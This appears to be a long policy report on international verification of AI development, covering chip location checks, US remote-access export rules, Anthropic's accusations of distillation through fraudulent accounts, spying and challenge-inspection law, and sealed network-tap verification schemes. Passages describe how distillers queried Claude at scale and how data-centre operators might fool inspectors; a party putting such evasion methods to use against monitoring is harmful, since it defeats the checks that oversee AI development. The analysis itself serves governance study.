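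Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that secret controls in hardware would weaken everyone's security, since hackers and hostile governments would eventually find them. The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the American government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

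The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. A backdoor gives an outsider access to a customer's data, and a kill switch lets someone turn the chip off. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a short message. But buyers would struggle to confirm that the software does nothing else. A Chinese bank has little reason to trust code that the American government ordered Nvidia to install, just as an American bank would be wary of Chinese chips that sent data to Beijing.

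Supporters of the bill have overstated its protections. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, claims in a piece titled *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under Huizenga's wording, nothing in the section may be read as directing the department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that seriously weakens security. That falls short of a ban, because Nvidia would remain free to add such a feature. The group also says that timed location checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That may be true of a single check that reveals only a region, but the bill would also let officials record who uses each chip.

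In December 2025 Nvidia introduced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers track the performance of their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 it made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the server collects read-only operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chip, the software can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

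Customers can read the program's code, which partly answers the charge that it is spyware. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' buildings after delivery, but it has not disclosed its procedures or any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly one in 200 of the about 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch estimates exist worldwide. Nvidia's authority comes from its contracts and market power, since a neocloud that refused would struggle to find equally good chips elsewhere.

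Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would let anyone switch off a chip found where it shouldn't be. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to run an advanced processor and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. This licence check would be far more useful to a treaty body than a location report, but it would also closely resemble the kill switch that China accused Nvidia of building.

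### Identity checks on people who rent chips

Chinese companies can avoid smuggling by renting American chips in a third country. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. It changed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing controls by using foreign data centres. (The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", a label that covers ordinary AI chips and not only ASI.)

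The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked, The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. One H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so:

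12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This matches TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of 330 for more advanced chips.

The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, but the threshold allows more computing than the MIRI draft would. At half speed, 750 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and in a year they could do three times the computing that DeepSeek-R1 took. A Chinese company could also rent chips below the threshold at each of several data centres, as long as the data centres did not share work, which would make them count as linked.

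Private companies do most of the monitoring. BIS holds the supplier responsible, so the supplier has to question the data centre, and the data centre has to find out who owns its customers. Suppliers must keep records of these checks. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier cannot avoid asking. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a violation if a data centre will not answer. The National Law Review treats the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Under either reading, a data centre that protects its customers' privacy may lose its supply of chips.

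The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the date. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

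BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Congress may soon fill part of this legal gap with the AI Overwatch Act, which also restricts remote access and is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS makes "contestable assertions" about past arrangements. The agency maintains, for example, that suppliers already needed a licence where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it urges violators to report themselves.

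Nvidia had already told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia now says it will apply the November rule worldwide and supports a law to authorise it. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two governments, and promised "necessary measures" in reply.

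### AI companies watching for distillation

A company that cannot get enough chips can save computing by training its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic made one of the most detailed public accusations of distillation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it claimed that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

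| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, sometimes with help from other companies. It looked for large groups of accounts that acted together and asked narrow, repetitive questions about the abilities most useful for training, such as coding and step-by-step reasoning. The three laboratories did not immediately respond to press requests for comment. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee.

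Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts or what the answers were for. The alleged totals also vary too much between companies to support a single conclusion. DeepSeek has reported using about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train smaller ones. MiniMax's alleged total is about 16 times that number, easily enough to make a difference in training. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000, and some of those exchanges could have been tests or comparisons.

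The legal basis is mainly contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models, and the company does not offer its service in China. Copyright helps less, because American law gives little or no protection to machine-written text with no human author. Critics also found this complaint odd coming from a developer that had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That case weakens any general claim that AI companies respect the ownership of training material, though it does not make the accusation false.

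Monitoring for distillation covers every customer, including those who have done nothing wrong. A university team building a set of test questions, or a start-up comparing several models, might also send thousands of similar requests from linked accounts. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. This makes it harder for a violator to switch services, but could also spread one company's mistakes to the others.

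### What a wrongly suspected party can do

People and companies under suspicion have very different remedies. Someone charged with a crime has the most protection, while a customer quietly dropped by a supplier has almost none.

| Suspected party | Main remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Person charged with smuggling | A criminal trial, where the defence can challenge the tracker evidence | Shipments may stop and business may suffer long before the trial |
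| Company facing a civil fine | Notice and a hearing before an administrative judge | The hearing takes place within the Commerce Department's own system |
| Company refused an export licence | An appeal inside the department | No independent judge |
| Company on the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist | A request to the committee of agencies that runs the list | A majority can add a name, but removal takes a unanimous vote |
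| Customer of a data centre that stops serving it | A contract claim | The data centre can say that American law left it no choice |
| AI user whose account is closed | An appeal to the AI company | The company judges its own accusation |

Companies have fewer grounds for challenging export-control decisions in court than for challenging those of most American agencies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute used to challenge federal regulators, and Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would extend that exemption to chip checks. A company could still argue that an official had violated the constitution or acted without any legal authority. The doubts about the November rule therefore matter in practice, because lack of authority is one of the few arguments a data centre could bring to court.

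If a technical fault, such as a broken network, kept a chip from confirming its location, Huizenga's text would give the chip's owner a reasonable time for repairs before anyone had to report the failure. Nvidia has promised nothing comparable for Fleet Intelligence.

Many of those affected are not suspected of wrongdoing. A Chinese-owned start-up in Singapore that wants 1,000 H100s for medical research falls under the November rule simply because of its parent company. BIS may grant the data centre a licence, but the start-up faces no accusation that it could disprove. The Chinese government can respond in more ways than the start-up can, and it has already summoned Nvidia.

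### Safety, national advantage and commercial protection

American officials mostly justify these measures as a way to stay ahead of China. FDD Action (2026), a conservative lobbying group that supports the Chip Security Act, describes a "global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". Some of the dangers officials have in mind are real even without superintelligence, since advanced AI might help a hostile army or someone trying to make a biological weapon. But preventing a rival from getting a technology is different from preventing everyone from developing it unsafely.

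The exemptions suggest that fear of dangerous AI was not the main motive. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department could waive the chip checks if, among other conditions, they burdened American competitiveness too heavily. The November rule restricts a Chinese company that rents chips for cancer research but not an American one that uses a hundred times as many to pursue superintelligence. It also abolished a Biden-era control, never enforced, on exporting the weights of advanced models. The November rule does exempt systems that only recommend products or content, so its designers gave some thought to what the chips are used for. Even so, people who mainly feared dangerous AI would have begun with the largest training runs, most of which are in the United States.

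Some supporters reply that national advantage is a safety measure. If the most careful developers are American, a longer lead gives them more time to test their systems before a rival catches up. Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development while blocking chip sales to China relies on this argument. The argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to proceed carefully, which American export law does not require. A government could make the argument much more credible by placing limits on its own companies too.

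Suspicion about motives also affects US domestic politics. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said the controversy around Jensen Huang had driven the November rule, VOA reported. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, described the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Both could be right, since the loophole was years old and the scandal made it hard to ignore.

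Distillation is the clearest case where a safety argument could hide a commercial interest. Anthropic argues that copied models may lack its safeguards and could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a rival can copy useful answers without copying the refusals. But Anthropic would have the same commercial reason to object to a safe copy, which its terms would also forbid. Its evidence would be more persuasive if an independent body checked the accounts and tested the suspected copies for missing safeguards.

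Advocates of AI safety can also use national rivalry as cover. The CAIS Action Fund belongs to a group that warns of extinction from AI, yet it promotes the Chip Security Act as a way to keep American AI "dominant globally". It may believe this, or it may think that Congress will not vote for chip tracking on safety grounds. Either way, Chinese officials can quote the argument as proof that location checks are a tool of American power, which would make it harder to propose the same checks later as a neutral part of a treaty.

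A chip registry built for national advantage could still be useful to a treaty. To find hidden chips, inspectors would need years of sales and location records, which they could not easily reconstruct later. Whether current policy produces records a treaty could use depends partly on how Chinese buyers respond. The CAIS Action Fund expects location checks to let American companies export more chips, because the government would no longer have to ban sales to every country where smuggling is a risk. Huizenga's text calls for the Commerce Department to consider relaxing its controls in this way. If the department tightens them instead, more buyers will turn to Chinese chips, which Washington's records will not cover.

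## Spying and inspection between states

American chip records show little about what anyone computes inside China. A government that wants to know more can spy or get permission to inspect. International law treats the two very differently, but the MIRI draft deliberately combines them.

### The law on peacetime spying

No general treaty bans spying in peacetime. Nearly every country makes it a crime for foreigners to spy on it, and most governments with an intelligence service spy on others. Some international lawyers hold that states may do whatever no rule forbids. Others reply that spying often breaks a different rule, such as the one against sending agents into another country without its consent.

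Governments have mostly punished individual spies without settling whether spying between states is lawful. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its airspace and asked the UN Security Council to condemn such flights as aggression. The Council rejected the motion by seven votes to two. A Soviet court sentenced the pilot to ten years, and Moscow later exchanged him for one of its own agents. International judges have had little chance to settle the question. In 2013 Australian officers seized papers from a lawyer who was helping Timor-Leste challenge Australia's alleged bugging of the Timorese cabinet room. Timor-Leste sued at the International Court of Justice, which ordered Australia to stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia then returned the papers, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the bugging was lawful.

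The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another state over matters the other is free to decide for itself. Copying a laboratory's files doesn't force a state to do anything, so spying alone would rarely break this rule. Threatening to publish the files unless the government closed the laboratory might break it.

Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is a more promising basis for objecting, but governments disagree about how it applies to hacking. Britain said in 2018 that there was no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. France took the opposite view in 2019, and in 2024 the African Union declared any unauthorised access to computers in another state unlawful.

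The best-known attempt to clarify the law on this is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which 19 experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is not legally binding, but government lawyers often consult it. Its Rule 32 holds that peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", but that the method used might. By the reasoning of most of the experts, an American agency working remotely from Maryland could copy the training logs of a laboratory in Hangzhou without breaking any rule, however valuable the logs were. Most also thought that sending an agent into the building with a memory stick would violate Chinese sovereignty. If the intrusion disabled the laboratory's servers, it would no longer be only espionage, and stricter rules would apply.

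The United States and China have made one promise to each other about spying. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets online to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge was not legally binding, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. It also depends on motive, which is hard to prove. An agency that breaks into a laboratory to check the size of a training run could also copy the model's weights, and the victim would have no way of knowing which was the aim.

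### Treaties that protect watching

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles. Neither side would accept foreign inspectors, so they relied on satellites and other national technical means to monitor compliance. Article XII prohibited each side from interfering with the other's technical means, such as by blinding a satellite with a laser, and from deliberately concealing things in ways that impeded verification, such as by hiding a missile site under a tent.

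The duties did not stop arguments. A companion agreement on offensive missiles had the same wording, and the Soviet government invoked it to complain when American crews put large weather shelters over missile silos during repairs. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty did not allow. The satellites found the building easily, but the Soviet government took six years to admit the violation. Enforcement that slow would be useless against a training run that takes months.

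Article X of the MIRI draft copies both ABM duties almost word for word but applies them to a much wider set of methods, because the draft's definition of national technical means includes cyber operations. If a Chinese data centre found an American hacker in its network and shut him out, the United States could claim that China had interfered with verification. The draft protects only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", so whether it protects hacking depends on the disputed question of whether hacking violates sovereignty. Unlike the MIRI draft, the similar clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 expressly mentions respect for sovereignty.

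The duty not to conceal has a similar problem. The ABM Treaty exempted each side's existing construction practices, but the draft leaves out that exemption. Data-centre operators encrypt their traffic and put equipment indoors for ordinary reasons, and both practices make a site harder to monitor. Negotiators would need to list which security practices remained acceptable. The START I missile treaty of 1991 offers a model. It required the two sides to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. That left much less to argue about than a general ban on concealment would have.

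A sensible revision would protect only sensors that work from outside a country's territory, such as satellites. It would not change the status of hacking, which is tolerated at best. The coalition would lose some intelligence, but few governments would sign a treaty that seemed to oblige them to leave their networks open to foreign spies.

Countries other than the United States and China would give up more than they received. Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, but also to protect commercial and state secrets. A German or Indian company that declared its chips to the coalition would therefore be reporting to two foreign intelligence services, despite the confidentiality rules.

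### Countries that never agreed

A treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it. A non-party would be free to encrypt its traffic, hide its chips and arrest foreign agents, but it could not lawfully stop foreign satellites from photographing its territory, since states have long accepted observation from orbit. The legality of hacking its laboratories would remain disputed, as the *Tallinn Manual* describes, and the treaty's parties could not settle the dispute by agreeing among themselves that the hacking was justified.

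The MIRI draft encourages but does not require members to look for dangerous AI work in these countries and to help each other monitor them. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because any government that feared superintelligence would spy anyway. They also say that giving an international body a strong enough intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented.

The coalition would therefore depend on what its members chose to share. Intelligence from member states has helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to pursue secret enrichment in Iran and undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. But shared intelligence can be wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003. Under the MIRI draft, "credible evidence" against a non-party could lead to coercive measures, so it matters who checks the evidence, and only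 the United States and China would be sure of seeing all of it.

### Challenge inspections

When intelligence points to a particular building, someone has to inspect it in person. A challenge inspection lets one country demand this at short notice. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their version on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty | MIRI draft |
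|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 of 51 members must vote for it | All members, at first the United States and China, must agree |
| Can the suspected state block it alone? | No, and it has no vote | No | Yes, if it sits on the council |
| Timing | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours before inspectors enter the site | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
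| Use so far | None | Treaty not in force | – |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's council can stop a challenge inspection only if 31 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A country with a serious suspicion should therefore nearly always get its inspection, yet no government has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A request is a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, could be humiliated if inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return.

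The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had a better record. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections of declared bases a year without a vote or an accusation, and the two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. The MIRI draft sets a similar limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but its procedure is more like the one that nobody has used than like New START's.

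Under the draft, the United States and China could each block an inspection of a suspected site in their own country or a friendly one. The council would also need consensus to declare a violation, so neither power could be found in breach against its will. Each would already have inspectors at the other's declared data centres, but this would not help with secret sites, which challenge inspections are meant to check.

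Scher and colleagues designed the council around two constraints: no agreement would work without both powers, and neither is likely to join a body that could overrule it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accuser and the accused from voting, which would leave nobody to vote in a council of two. It would be simpler to give each power the right to a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory, as New START did. Some inspections would be wasted, but a power could inspect without accusing the other of a violation.

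Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, which they say is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. A veto under the MIRI draft would be harder to treat this way, because the treaty would give the country the right to use it.

The 24-hour deadline works better for finding chips than for finding out what they have computed. Nobody can empty a large hall overnight unseen, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the wait. But an operator could erase the drives in minutes or send a model out over a cable. The limit of 20 visits a year could also be too low. In the earlier screening example, two rounds of checks left about 110 suspicious sites. If they were all in one country, visiting them would take more than five years.

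### Three inspections or seven

Disputes over the number of inspections have ended negotiations before. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Soviet officials feared that the inspectors would spy. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

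Seven inspections a year could have given a much better chance of catching a secret test than three. Suppose sensors recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But if only one of the 100 tremors were a secret test, the chances from random visits would be 3 and 7 per cent, both too low to deter a determined cheat.

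The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. Both went on testing underground for decades.

An AI agreement could end the same way, limiting only what satellites can see. It might cap the size of data centres without restricting algorithms or small clusters. Such a treaty would be worth having if dangerous training needed a very large site. But it would become less useful as training methods improved, and developers would have a reason to move their work into areas that nobody inspected.

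### When the inspectors were spies

Iraq is the clearest case of inspection serving as cover for espionage. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM borrowed many of its staff from governments, and it needed those governments' intelligence because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment.

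From the mid-1990s some inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security units that moved the hidden material around. This was spying, but it served the commission's purpose. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also spied for its own ends, without the knowledge of the commission's leaders. For about three years it had used the commission's work, including the network that carried pictures from the monitoring cameras, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

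Some of the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Anyone who tracked their movements and communications to find missile parts also learned how to find him. Even an honest inspector could therefore have gathered information valuable for an attack. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left, and UNSCOM never returned. Its successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll so that they would not answer to their own governments.

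Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, American and Chinese inspectors would openly represent their governments at training sites, and the two countries' intelligence services would receive their reports. This is at least more honest than UNSCOM, since neither power would mistake the inspectors for neutral officials. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site, but an experienced engineer could still remember how a rival's laboratory arranges its chips.

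### Why better monitoring can expose more secrets

The War on the Rocks article argues more broadly from cases like these that every additional measure of assurance may expose something strategically valuable. If governments limit the exposure, they leave more doubt about whether the other side is cheating. Opponents at home then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

How much an inspection reveals beyond what it is meant to check depends on the technology. The article draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays where it is and has one purpose, so a satellite can count silos without learning much else. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. AI data centres fall in between, because they are big industrial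 sites but the same chips may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

AI increases the risk that inspections will expose secrets, because it can help analyse what inspectors collect. Even a monthly statement saying only that a laboratory has complied could, over time, reveal the timing of its experiments, particularly if an analyst compared it with hiring, power use and published papers. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn by using future models to analyse records that look harmless today.

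The history of nuclear testing suggests that the argument is partly right. Seismology improved so much after 1963 that an international network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which probably had a yield below one kiloton. Governments didn't have to open any more secret sites to get this improvement, so better monitoring doesn't always mean more exposure. Power meters outside a data centre might bring a similar gain for AI. But better sensors had not ended the demand for more certainty by 1999, when the American Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests and opponents cited doubts about verification.

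The article's answer is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system itself separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country can confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not see is not enough. The article calls it a conjecture that such a system can work for AI against a hostile state.

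### Checking without seeing

Arms controllers began working on this problem as a way to verify nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its radiation would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a sealed device that measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. British and Norwegian scientists built and tested one together. The main difficulty is getting both sides to trust the device, because the host fears that it hides a transmitter and the inspector fears that it is rigged to show green.

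A simpler barrier limits where inspectors may go. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of each other's former missile factories. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but could not enter the factory. Checking only at the gate worked because a missile is too big to smuggle out. It would prove much less at a data centre, because a trained model can be sent out over a cable.

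Zero-knowledge proofs do the filtering mathematically, letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Tsinghua University scholar Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of small calculations, but the time needed rises steeply for larger ones. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter language model had processed one input correctly, while the processing itself takes around a second or less. Proving a whole frontier training run this way is far from feasible.

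Sealed analysis is more practical. A closed computer processes the secrets and outputs only a verdict. The version below combines parts that Baker and colleagues discuss, including network taps that both sides have vetted and small clusters that both can guard.

1. American and Chinese engineers agree on a design for a tap that copies the data passing between groups of chips. They take some of the finished taps apart at random to look for tampering, and install the rest.
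2. The tap divides the data into short segments and computes a fingerprint of each, a string of digits that would change if anyone altered the segment. The data stays with the operator. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, from which they cannot reconstruct it.
3. The operator declares which job produced each segment, such as answering customers' questions or an approved training run.
4. Weeks later, the inspectors pick segments at random. The operator could not have known which they would choose.
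5. The operator loads those segments, with the code and data behind them, into a sealed cluster that has no outside connection and guards from both countries. The cluster checks the segments against the fingerprints, runs the declared jobs again and compares the results.
6. The cluster reports whether everything matched. Both sides then watch the operator erase it.

Random sampling is what makes the scheme affordable. If a fraction f of the segments came from a hidden job, and the inspectors checked n of them, then:

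chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If chips run at half their peak speed, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would be about 8 per cent of a month's work for 10,000 H100s, and checking 37 segments would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The same run would be only 0.064 per cent of a year's work for 100,000 H100s, and inspectors would need to check about 4,700 segments for the same chance. If each segment covered one minute's work by 128 chips, a sealed cluster of 128 similar chips could rerun all 4,700 in a little over three days. The data centre that both sides had to trust could therefore be quite small.

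The calculation assumes that rerunning a hidden job always exposes it, but two chips can produce slightly different numbers from the same program, and any difference changes the fingerprint completely. The operator would have to force its chips to give identical results, or the inspectors would have to accept near matches, which a cheat might exploit. An operator could also declare a forbidden run under an innocent description. The rerun would match, so the sealed cluster would also have to examine what the code was for. Inspectors should take the same number of samples every month so that the number doesn't reveal when the laboratory is busy.

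None of this is ready to use. Baker and colleagues list the taps, the trusted clusters and the method for proving that a site ran only what it declared as unsolved problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture traffic for later checking. Even a perfect version would cover only data centres that inspectors already knew about. No sealed computer can show that a country has no other chips, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a negative as a separate difficulty from protecting secrets.

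Engineers also need to know which claims to check, because some tools can test only one, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The group, which builds such tools, wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Confirming that a data centre is running a model that has passed certain safety tests is a different task from confirming that it is not training a new one.

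### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The most recent attempt to find common ground is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum in November. The researchers propose starting with concrete claims that both countries could check, and describe three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Embedded auditors, cryptographic checks and network taps, respectively, would be plausible examples. The researchers also want the two countries to develop verification methods that both trust, though they say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They do not speak for their governments, but their paper shows that researchers in both countries can agree on an agenda.

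China's record in the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s suggests it would resist parts of the MIRI draft. Chinese diplomats opposed using other countries' intelligence to trigger inspections and wanted a higher voting threshold for approving them. The negotiators compromised on 30 votes out of 51. Accepting a treaty that protected American hacking as verification would be a much bigger concession. Cryptographic checks like those Dong favours would be easier to accept, because the inspected country keeps its data and the same rule applies to both sides.

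The United States would resist partly because it is ahead. The War on the Rocks article describes a modest bargain in which both countries continue to develop AI but declare their largest training runs, so that neither is taken by surprise. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would gain little from warning its rival. Companies could also object. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do, and their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

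Even the planned US-China channel for AI incidents raises these problems on a smaller scale. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

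If he is right, permanent inspectors in each other's laboratories are a long way off. A joint project to build and attack a network tap would require much less of either government. The engineers could test it on a small cluster running a public model, so there would be no secrets to protect. They would need to start well before any treaty, because each country would probably want its own specialists to spend years trying to break the device before relying on it.

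## The difference between lawful and unlawful force

Inspectors can report a violation of AI limits, but someone else has to make the violator stop, perhaps by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks governments may use such force but private citizens may not. He explains why in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, published after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

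### Force that people can predict and avoid

The humorist P. J. O'Rourke remarked that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, because a person who refuses to pay is fined, then jailed, and then shot for trying to escape. Yudkowsky agrees that law rests on force, but he thinks that in a well-run state this force differs from what people ordinarily call violence. People can learn the rules, so they can predict when the state will use force and avoid it, for example by paying their taxes. The force also comes from a few known sources, such as a country, a state, a county and a city.

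Yudkowsky wants a law along the lines of the MIRI draft, and he thinks most people would find it easy to obey because they have no plans to build an illegal data centre. Altman would have to obey it like everyone else, and Yudkowsky wants its enforcement to be the only violence Altman has to fear.

Force can be predictable and avoidable and still be unlawful. If a gang collects the same fee from every shop on the first of the month, shopkeepers know what to expect and can stay safe by paying. The gang's force is unlawful because nobody authorised it. Yudkowsky says lawful force comes from "specially licensed" sources. It is usually clear who grants the licence within a country, but often unclear between countries.

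### The TIME article

Yudkowsky had proposed using force to uphold a ban three years earlier, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for armed forces, and a record of every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

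The article reached the White House briefing room. A Fox News reporter asked about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and the press secretary laughed, according to Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quoted the controversial sentence in full. Others paraphrased it more freely, including Pirate Wires in its headline, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons.

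Yudkowsky says he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after losing a data centre to conventional weapons. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons. The article supports his account, since it never proposes a nuclear attack. But he also wrote in it that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, so it is easy to see why readers misunderstood him.

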